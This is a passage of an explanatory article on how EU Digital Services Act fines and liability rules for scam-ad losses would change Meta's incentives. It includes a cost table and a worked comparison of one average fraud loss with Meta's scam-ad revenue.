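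### What each approach does to the revenue incentive

| Cost to Meta | Size | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA fine | Up to about $12 billion | A graver, longer or repeated breach |
| DSA daily penalty | Up to about $27 million a day | Each day of ignoring a decision |
| EU liability to banks | About $2,460 for an average loss | Each refunded loss that follows an ignored report |
| Full liability in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion, by Meta's estimate | Each scam loss linked to Meta |

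Liability for losses affects the profit from each ad more directly. At September 2026 exchange rates, the average loss of €2,155 is about $2,460. Meta's internal estimates imply that it earns $1.28 per thousand scam impressions, so one average loss equals its revenue from about 1.9 million impressions. The reporter Jeff Horwitz spent about $300 on his test ads and heard from more than three dozen people. If one of them had lost the average amount, that loss would have been about eight times what Meta earned from the ads.

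Under full liability, Meta would have a reason to lower a suspected scammer's chance of winning the auction long before it was 95% certain of fraud. It might also reject honest small advertisers, especially new ones selling financial products, because blocking them would cost it less than an occasional large claim. The EU's narrower rule avoids much of the risk to honest advertisers, but it lets Meta keep the revenue from every scam ad that nobody reports.

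The narrower rule also gives platforms a reason to make reporting difficult, since they owe less when they receive fewer valid reports. The DSA counters this by requiring a usable reporting system, and the Commission's case includes Meta's inadequate reporting tools. Better tools would protect users directly and, once the payment rules apply, make it harder for Meta to claim that it did not know about an ad.
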